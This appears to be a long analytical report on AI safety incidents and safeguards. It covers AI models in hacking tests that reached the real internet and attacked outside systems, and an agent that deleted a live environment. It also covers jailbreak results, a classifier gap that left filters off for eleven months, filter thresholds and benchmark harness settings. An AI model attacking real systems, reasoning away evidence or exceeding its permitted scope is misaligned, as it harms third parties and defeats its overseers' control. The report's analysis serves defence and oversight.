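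The two disclosures report rates that measure different things. One is six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, and the other is 10 in 122, or about 8%. Although the second rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, the difference doesn't show that open internet access is far more dangerous when it is deliberate, or that Anthropic's models behave much better in Anthropic's tests.

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI's runs |
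|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A break-in at a real organization | Any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts |
| Runs in the total | 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access | 122 with internet access switched on |
| Exercises | Not broken down | One challenge, on two simulated networks |
| Models | Not broken down | Seven, including Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35 |
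| Method of review | An automated search, which missed some transcripts | Automated scans and expert reading of the full set |

The biggest reason the two counts differ is probably that AISI includes failed attempts and Anthropic doesn't. The most serious attempts AISI recorded failed, so its count might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's count would be higher if it included every run in which a model attacked an outside system and failed, but the July disclosure doesn't give the number of those runs.

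The two totals also cover different kinds of runs. In many of the 141,006 runs, the model may have been able to find the flag where it was supposed to be, which would have left it little reason to reach the internet even if it could. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but says some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

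AISI's 8% is not a stable estimate. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left, so the runs influenced each other. Subtracting GPT-5.6 Sol's one run with an unsanctioned action from the total leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models. The choice of model seems to have mattered, but a few connected runs could have produced much of the gap.

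Measuring the effect of the permission itself would require running one model through the same exercise in four configurations, with internet access on or off and the prompt describing that access correctly or incorrectly. The internet would have to be a convincing imitation, since the test is meant to show whether the model attacks strangers.

### Operational failure or misaligned models?

Alignment here means whether a model acts as its developer intends, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models had used access that was left open to them, without breaking out of anything or pursuing goals of their own. They had been told to attack and that they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the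 simulation.

A month later, Anthropic's position had shifted. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence so as to keep believing in the simulation. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the false statement in the prompt had contributed.

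Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had been asking Anthropic for details. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient. He pointed out that Mythos 5 had correctly identified what its action would mean on the real internet and had then reasoned that conclusion away, which is hard to attribute to a network setting. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the logs, so nobody outside the company could check its claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attacks. He asked what the 141,006 runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later.

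The assessment of 9 September answered some of his questions. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported that a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, had found no other incident of similar severity. It also withdrew its main argument from July, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on their own statements.

The experiments behind this reversal tested whether the models attacked only because someone had misinformed them about the network. If so, correcting the information should stop them. Anthropic edited the transcripts shortly before a harmful step and had the models continue from there.

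Hints that the internet was real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Adding them just before it committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, because separate copies that saw each piece from the run on its own judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Only an unmistakable statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

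Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already recognized that its target was a real company, so further proof of this did not change its behavior. Without a clear statement that it was not allowed to attack, it acted against the real website in about 69% of replays. A banner on the site forbidding access lowered this to about 23%, nearly all of which was reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator lowered it to zero.

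The operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since one sentence about scope in the prompt would probably have prevented its attack. It also fits the fourth incident, in which the model tried to quit and couldn't. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described that model as fundamentally confused about what was happening. The explanation is much weaker for Mythos 5, which mostly went ahead despite having better information.

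Anthropic discusses the weaknesses of these experiments at length. The replays start in the middle of a run, so the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. Other AI models graded most of the results, and the absolute percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

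AISI's runs are further evidence against a purely operational explanation. AISI had opened the network on purpose, and it doesn't list a false statement about internet access among the causes, but Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in simulated versions of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

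Replays of AISI's incident with other models also suggest that, in the same situation, whether an attack began depended mostly on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

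One of AISI's findings seems to conflict with Anthropic's. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's replays, a plain statement had stopped the original attack. The position of the statement may explain part of the discrepancy. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the model's input, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. A fact in a summary could lose influence in the same way.

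The replays suggest that choosing a better-behaved model would help, but not reliably. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, declined every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package. But it almost never declined at the point where the research model had started attacking its neighbors on the network. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates probably overstate how often the models would take such actions in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake.

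Another possible cause is that Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters. Anthropic later ran its current filters over the transcripts from the first three incidents. They flagged all three within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Leaving the filters on would therefore have stopped the tests before any intrusion happened. When given only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run. This supports the claim that Casar had questioned, although Anthropic was testing its own filters.

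The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and nothing in the evidence contradicts this. A model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real target would also have prevented most of the harm. But an operator who cannot retrain a vendor's model can still close a network connection in minutes. AISI (2026) therefore says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

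### Labels, defaults and borrowed access

Wrong permissions have also caused trouble in ordinary workplace software, though much less is public about these cases than about Cloudflare's outage or Anthropic's tests.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an organization's e-mail and documents. Organizations can label a message confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing messages with that label. In January 2026, an error in Microsoft's code caused Copilot to summarize labelled e-mails in users' "sent" and "drafts" folders despite these rules. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, which would make this a milder failure than a leak between colleagues. But the customers' settings were correct throughout, so only a test with a labelled message would have revealed the fault.

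Many companies run their IT help desks on ServiceNow's software, which includes AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that these agents could find one another and pass on tasks by default. An agent with few permissions could therefore get work done by an agent with more, including work prompted by malicious text. For example, a help-desk assistant that may only draft e-mails could in effect send them by calling another agent that has permission to. AppOmni showed that such an attack was possible but did not report one on a real customer. AppOmni also sells products that look for risky settings of this kind, so it has an interest in making the danger look serious. The danger is harder to establish than the default setting, which an administrator can check without relying on AppOmni's judgment.

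In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed Amazon employees, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, which interrupted an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product for 13 hours. Amazon confirmed an interruption but said the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any other tool could have caused the same problem. Even if Amazon is right about the permissions, they explain only how Kiro was able to delete the environment. Outsiders would need the agent's logs to judge whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen to do so.

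## What happens when an output filter is switched off, loosened or tightened?

Anthropic and AISI both switched off the filters against hacking in the tests described above, so their results do not show how much difference a filter would have made. Companies seldom publish results for the same model with a filter on and off. Anthropic has published such a comparison for its own filters, and it suggests that a good filter can stop most attempts to misuse a model while refusing few extra harmless requests. But the number of harmless requests refused can rise quickly when someone sets the filter's threshold too low.

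### From a score to an action

When an answer's score exceeds the threshold, the software can block the answer, log it, or alert a person. An operator can often use one of these functions without the others.

Operators can test a new threshold on real traffic by setting the filter to log the answers it would block, while users still receive them. If the filter instead blocks answers without logging them, it protects users from those answers, but the operator can't tell how many it blocks each day.

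Each function can also have its own threshold. The help-desk assistant blocks answers that score above 0.5. The IT team could also log everything above 0.3, which would let them see which answers narrowly got through without blocking any more of the answers employees receive. It could then set an alert for any hour with more than 20 blocked answers.

The assistant's log currently records only blocked answers, with one entry for each. The log would be empty if someone switched the filter off, but it would also be empty after a week of harmless answers with the filter on.

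### What a threshold costs

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter scores each output from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter catches 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches 95% of the harmful outputs but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

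| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs blocked | 800 | 950 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless outputs wrongly blocked | 999 | 19,980 |
| Share of blocked outputs that were harmful | 44% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold prevents 150 more harmful outputs a day but blocks 18,981 more harmless ones, or about 127 for each harmful output prevented. The change is worthwhile only if letting a harmful output through is at least about 127 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which is clearly true of instructions for making a biological weapon but probably not of a rude remark.

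When harmful outputs are rarer, lowering the threshold blocks more harmless outputs for each harmful one it prevents. If only 10 of the million outputs were harmful and the filter blocked the same percentages of harmful and harmless outputs as before, the lower threshold would prevent one or two more harmful outputs a day and block about 19,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 12,700 for each harmful output prevented. A threshold that works well on a test set in which half the examples are harmful can therefore perform very badly on real traffic.

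The threshold also determines how much work the reviewers have. The filter flags 1,799 outputs a day at 0.9 and 20,930 at 0.5. If a person needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 60 hours of work a day at 0.9 and almost 700 at 0.5. Most operators would not pay for 700 hours, so they would have to read a sample or let another program sort the flags first.

A filter that removes false alarms can also remove real ones. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for bad behavior by the AI agents that its staff use. A second stage discards flags that look like false alarms, and about 50 cases a week then reach a human researcher. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. Without such a step, researchers would have too many false alarms to review, but it makes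 the first stage's detection rate a poor guide to what a person eventually sees.

### The same model with and without a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the kind of comparison that the intrusions could not provide. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden content, mainly about chemical weapons and similar dangers. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, which Anthropic uses to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

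The researchers sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something it has been trained to refuse. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the classifiers account for the whole difference.

Wrongful refusals increased only slightly. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. An increase of that size would still mean 3,800 more refusals a day for a system that receives a million harmless requests daily. Running the classifiers also took 23.7% more computing power.

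Machine-written attacks don't adapt to a filter as a determined person would, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. The results concern two different versions. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer all of the forbidden questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The 0.38-point figure comes from a later version, which Anthropic opened to the public for testing in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of that test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

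The rounds had different participants and questions, so their results don't prove that reducing wrongful refusals weakened the filter. Still, it would be misleading to credit one filter with both the first version's perfect record and the second version's low rate of wrongful refusals.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces the computation needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier that reads the model's internal signals screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. A false alarm in the first stage causes the user at most a short delay, so the threshold for flagging can be low. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and about 1% extra computation. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours.

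That last result counts the attacks that succeeded with the filter on, without a figure for how many would have succeeded with it off. It also depends on who was attacking. thezvi reads Anthropic's August figures as showing that AISI has been much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and he doubts that AISI is near the limit of what attackers could do. Anthropic was also testing its own product in both studies. The drop from 86% to 4.4% is too large for these problems to explain fully, but skilled attackers could succeed considerably more than 4.4% of the time.

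### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on one large part of its traffic from May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

The traffic came from human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, but Anthropic concedes that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about.

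The cause was a single on/off flag. Anthropic had meant it for internal use only, but the vendors' traffic carried it too. It turned off both blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing reached a reviewer, and the only way to find a dangerous conversation afterwards was to go back to the raw transcripts.

If the configuration flag had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept recording dangerous requests from people outside the company, and a reviewer could have noticed within days that the model was answering them. Because it turned off both blocking and recording, the platforms flagged nothing, and anyone who checked only for flagged requests would have seen no sign of trouble.

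This setting had two of the kinds of fault described earlier. It was unsafe from the first day, so there was no earlier, correct value to compare it with. It also did more than its purpose required, because a team that wants to exempt its own staff from blocking has no obvious reason to stop keeping records. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

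### What the later review could and couldn't find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix weaknesses.

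Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but the review has a weak point in how it treats red-teaming. Anthropic says in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web reports that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker's questions would then look exactly like the work they were hired for. The subtraction leaves 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams. If the 30 came from that group, they could easily have missed a few bad cases. Even if 35 of the 378 had been worrying,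 a sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

The argument from short conversations is also weaker than it looks, because somebody could have got a lot of help across many of them. Anthropic reasons that building a biological weapon would take repeated help over weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,700 each. Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the report when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the separate requests in a weapons project may each look harmless. The published description of the review mentions flags on individual transcripts, but not a search through each person's whole history.

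thezvi disputes the premise itself. He thinks one conversation could help a great deal if it solved the one problem that was holding an attacker back. On the other hand, very few people want to build such weapons, and Anthropic found no trace of an attempt in a search that covered all of the affected traffic. The likeliest reading is that nothing terrible happened, and that luck and the rarity of such people had more to do with it than any safeguard did.

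Even so, Anthropic now says it should have rated the risk from its models in February as low rather than very low. It currently rates the risk for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. (Its misalignment rating also rose from very low to low in the same report, but because of how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.) The company's main worry is that there are probably other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

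Some evidence supports that worry. The same report describes misconfigured filters that failed to remove certain research transcripts from the training data for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a vendor's data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes.

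thezvi draws a practical conclusion about attackers. If someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had gone around them and had not found a jailbreak. The thousands of hours of red-teaming described above tested a filter that was on. They gave no information about the traffic that never reached it.

### Loosening a filter

Anthropic deliberately loosened one of its biology filters in 2026. Its model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, according to ai.rud.is, but its classifiers block a wider range of requests. The filter is therefore a large part of the difference between the two products for users.

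Fable 5's biology classifier blocked many harmless questions at first. Simply raising the threshold would have let through more harmful answers along with the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company instead rewrote the list of allowed and forbidden content in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The new classifier triggers on far fewer harmless requests, and the company says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful ones.

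Raising or lowering a threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as in the invented example. Retraining can reduce both, but it can also introduce new errors where the old classifier was reliable. "Generally" is therefore too vague for an operator, who would want to know how many harmful requests each version missed on the same test set.

Meta has loosened its filters on a far larger scale. Its moderation systems check what people post on Facebook and Instagram, not what a model writes, but they work much the same way, with a classifier, a score and a threshold. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, published in January 2025, the company said it would require much higher confidence before removing a post. It would also stop searching automatically for less serious violations and wait for someone to report them. Automatic searches would continue for terrorism, child sexual exploitation,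 drugs, fraud and scams.

Meta's reason was over-blocking. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals a day, even though the filter was right far more often than either of the hypothetical filters above.

The first results covered January to March 2025. Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. By Wired's count, the company removed about a third fewer items worldwide. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta said most other categories were largely unchanged.

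These figures show far fewer wrongful removals and somewhat more harmful content, as one would expect from a higher threshold. The rise in violent content was small in percentage points but roughly 30% to 50% in relative terms, on a platform with billions of users. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more violent content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the threshold, though. Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct in the same month, so some posts that it would have counted as violations in December were allowed in January. A rule change like this can lower the count of violations even if people see the same posts. Meta also counted the violations itself, and it didn't publish a comparison in which only the threshold changed.

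### Tightening a filter

Meta had moved its thresholds in the opposite direction in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's systems normally hid a comment when they gave it an 80% chance of breaking the rules on hostile speech. Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

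If the classifier's scores were accurate, a comment that scored exactly 25% had a three in four chance of being acceptable, and the new setting hid it. The real proportion of mistakes could have been higher or lower, because the same score may not mean the same thing in every language. In 2022, a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company had removed too much Arabic content, relative to Hebrew, during fighting in 2021.

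Human Rights Watch asked users to send in examples of Meta removing or suppressing posts about the conflict, and collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023. In *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), it judged that 1,049 of them involved peaceful posts in support of Palestine. Because users submitted the cases, they can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate or how many cases the lower threshold caused.

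Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, documented one case in more detail. Meta's systems had removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. The Board found that Meta had lowered its thresholds to deal with a surge of violent and hateful content, which also made it more likely to remove posts that broke no rule. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

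Meta had a plausible reason to act quickly, since hateful comments had increased sharply. A lower threshold catches more of them, but it also removes more permitted posts. War adds to these wrongful removals because people post more news, grief and anger that resemble the forbidden content. Human review of appeals would normally correct some of these errors, but no human reviewed the appeal in the Al-Shifa case.

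A filter can block too much even if it doesn't use a score. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer and showed an error message. Ars Technica and others found several more names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The names appeared to be on a fixed list that a separate program checked against the output. Ars Technica found that the same names caused no trouble through OpenAI's API, so the model itself could produce them. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and that name soon worked again. The company didn't explain the whole list.

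At least two of the names were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made false statements about the people. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the crime. It had also invented an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, a law professor. Blocking their names would stop such false statements, but it would also stop every true statement about them and every statement about other people with the same names. In the terms of the table above, the rule catches 100% of the harmful outputs about a person and wrongly blocks 100% of the harmless ones.

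The rule also gave strangers a way to interfere with other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely legible print could end a ChatGPT session. A website could presumably have stopped ChatGPT from summarizing its pages by including one of the names. The help-desk assistant would have a similar problem if its IT team blocked the word "password" after a leak, since many of the questions it is meant to answer are about passwords.

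### Filters that customers can adjust

Most operators use the filters that come with a cloud service instead of building their own. These services differ in what they block by default.

| Service | Categories that customers can adjust | Default | What "high" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content | Blocks medium and high severity | Microsoft's own descriptions conflict |
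| Google's Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content | Off for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models | "Block only high" is the loosest setting that still blocks anything |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt | No filter until the customer creates one | "High" strength is the strictest setting |

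Microsoft is the most restrictive of the three, since customers need its approval to turn a filter off. Google leaves the adjustable filters off unless the customer turns them on, but always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. Google's choice is defensible, because newer models refuse many harmful requests without a filter, and every filter blocks some harmless answers. But the retrieval experiments showed that a model's own refusals can weaken when it reads documents, and an operator who relied on those refusals would then have no adjustable filter to catch harmful answers.

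By default, Google's filters act on the probability that a text is harmful, while Microsoft's levels describe how severe the harm is. A filter that goes by probability may block a mild insult that is almost certainly harassment but let through a veiled threat of murder that is hard to classify. An operator therefore can't expect a "medium" threshold to block the same answers on both services.

Google also offers "block none" and "off" as separate values. An operator who wants the scores without any blocking should check that the value it chose still returns them.

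Suppose the company moves its help-desk assistant from a model on Microsoft's service to Gemini 3 on Google's. An engineer changes the service address and model name, tries a few ordinary questions and gets good answers. Microsoft's filter was on by default, so the engineer never had to write down its settings, and the adjustable filters on Google's service are off.

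## How much do instructions and runtime settings change behavior?

Instructions and runtime settings, such as the reasoning effort and how much of the conversation the model can still read, affect the answer itself, whereas an output filter acts on an answer the model has already written. Their measured effects vary widely. One line in a system prompt lowered a coding agent's score on one test by about 3%, while a different way of storing a model's earlier reasoning raised its score on a puzzle benchmark by at least 35 percentage points.

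### Three changes to a coding agent

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Customers who called the same models directly through the API did not have these problems.

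| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

A model that reasons longer tends to do better work, but users wait longer and use up their allowance faster. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". It hasn't published the test scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed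 a larger drop in quality or users objected to a slight one.

The second change was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can read why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. They discard it after a period of inactivity, so the next request has to process the whole conversation again. To make that request cheaper, Anthropic's engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

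Instead, the program repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. The model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started. The deletions also kept the cache from working, so a change meant to save computation probably increased it. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some users ran out of their allowance sooner than expected.

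The third change was a line in the system prompt telling the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one contributed (ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

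Anthropic doesn't explain why a word limit would make code worse. At each step, the model reads the text it wrote between earlier tool calls, so a tight limit may have removed useful working notes. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, which fits this explanation, but the ablation didn't test the explanation.

### Whether 3% is a large drop

The 3% figure is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't name the test, give the number of runs, or say whether it means 3% of the earlier score or three percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise, and the same is true of drops. To have an 80% chance of detecting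 a fall from 70% to 67% at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 3,700 independent attempts with each prompt. It would need fewer if it compared the two prompts on the same tasks.

Anthropic also ran several tests and reported the one that showed a drop. When a team tests many lines on many benchmarks, some scores will fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models, though both results came from the same test.

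If the drop was real and amounted to three percentage points, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would fail at about 30 more of them. Shorter messages don't justify that many extra failures, so Anthropic was right to remove the line. The effect is still small compared with most of the others in this section. It also can't explain most of the complaints, because they had begun in early March and the line was live for only four days. Anthropic described it as an "outsized effect on intelligence", which is a stronger claim than one 3% result supports.

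User evidence is suggestive but doesn't separate the causes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and deleted reasoning could each produce this pattern, and the two changes overlapped for 12 days. InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who said the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and who got better results from a script that counteracted them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the length limits.

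### Keeping or discarding a model's reasoning

Anthropic did not publish any measurement of how the deletion error affected the quality of Claude's work. The best numbers on this kind of setting come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test.

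The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, a process called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

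| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With effort held constant, changing the harness shifted the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort, 45.1 at high and 80.5 at low.

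The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the harness. Raising it from low to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness and less than one on the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Another likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work much of the game out again every turn, so more reasoning per turn helps make up for the loss. That doesn't explain why no reasoning beat low effort by almost 18 points on the Standard harness. An operator who tested reasoning effort with only one of these harnesses could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

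OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives only one combined score, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. The company had an interest in attributing the low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

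The Provider Adapter runs, which retained the reasoning, were also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, they cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the runs that didn't retain it. The games are quite unlike ordinary programming, so these scores can't be used to estimate how much the error in Claude Code affected its users. But they make it plausible that losing earlier reasoning could noticeably harm an agent's performance on long tasks.

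ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own features. News reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The Next Web conceded in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92.

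### Computing resources

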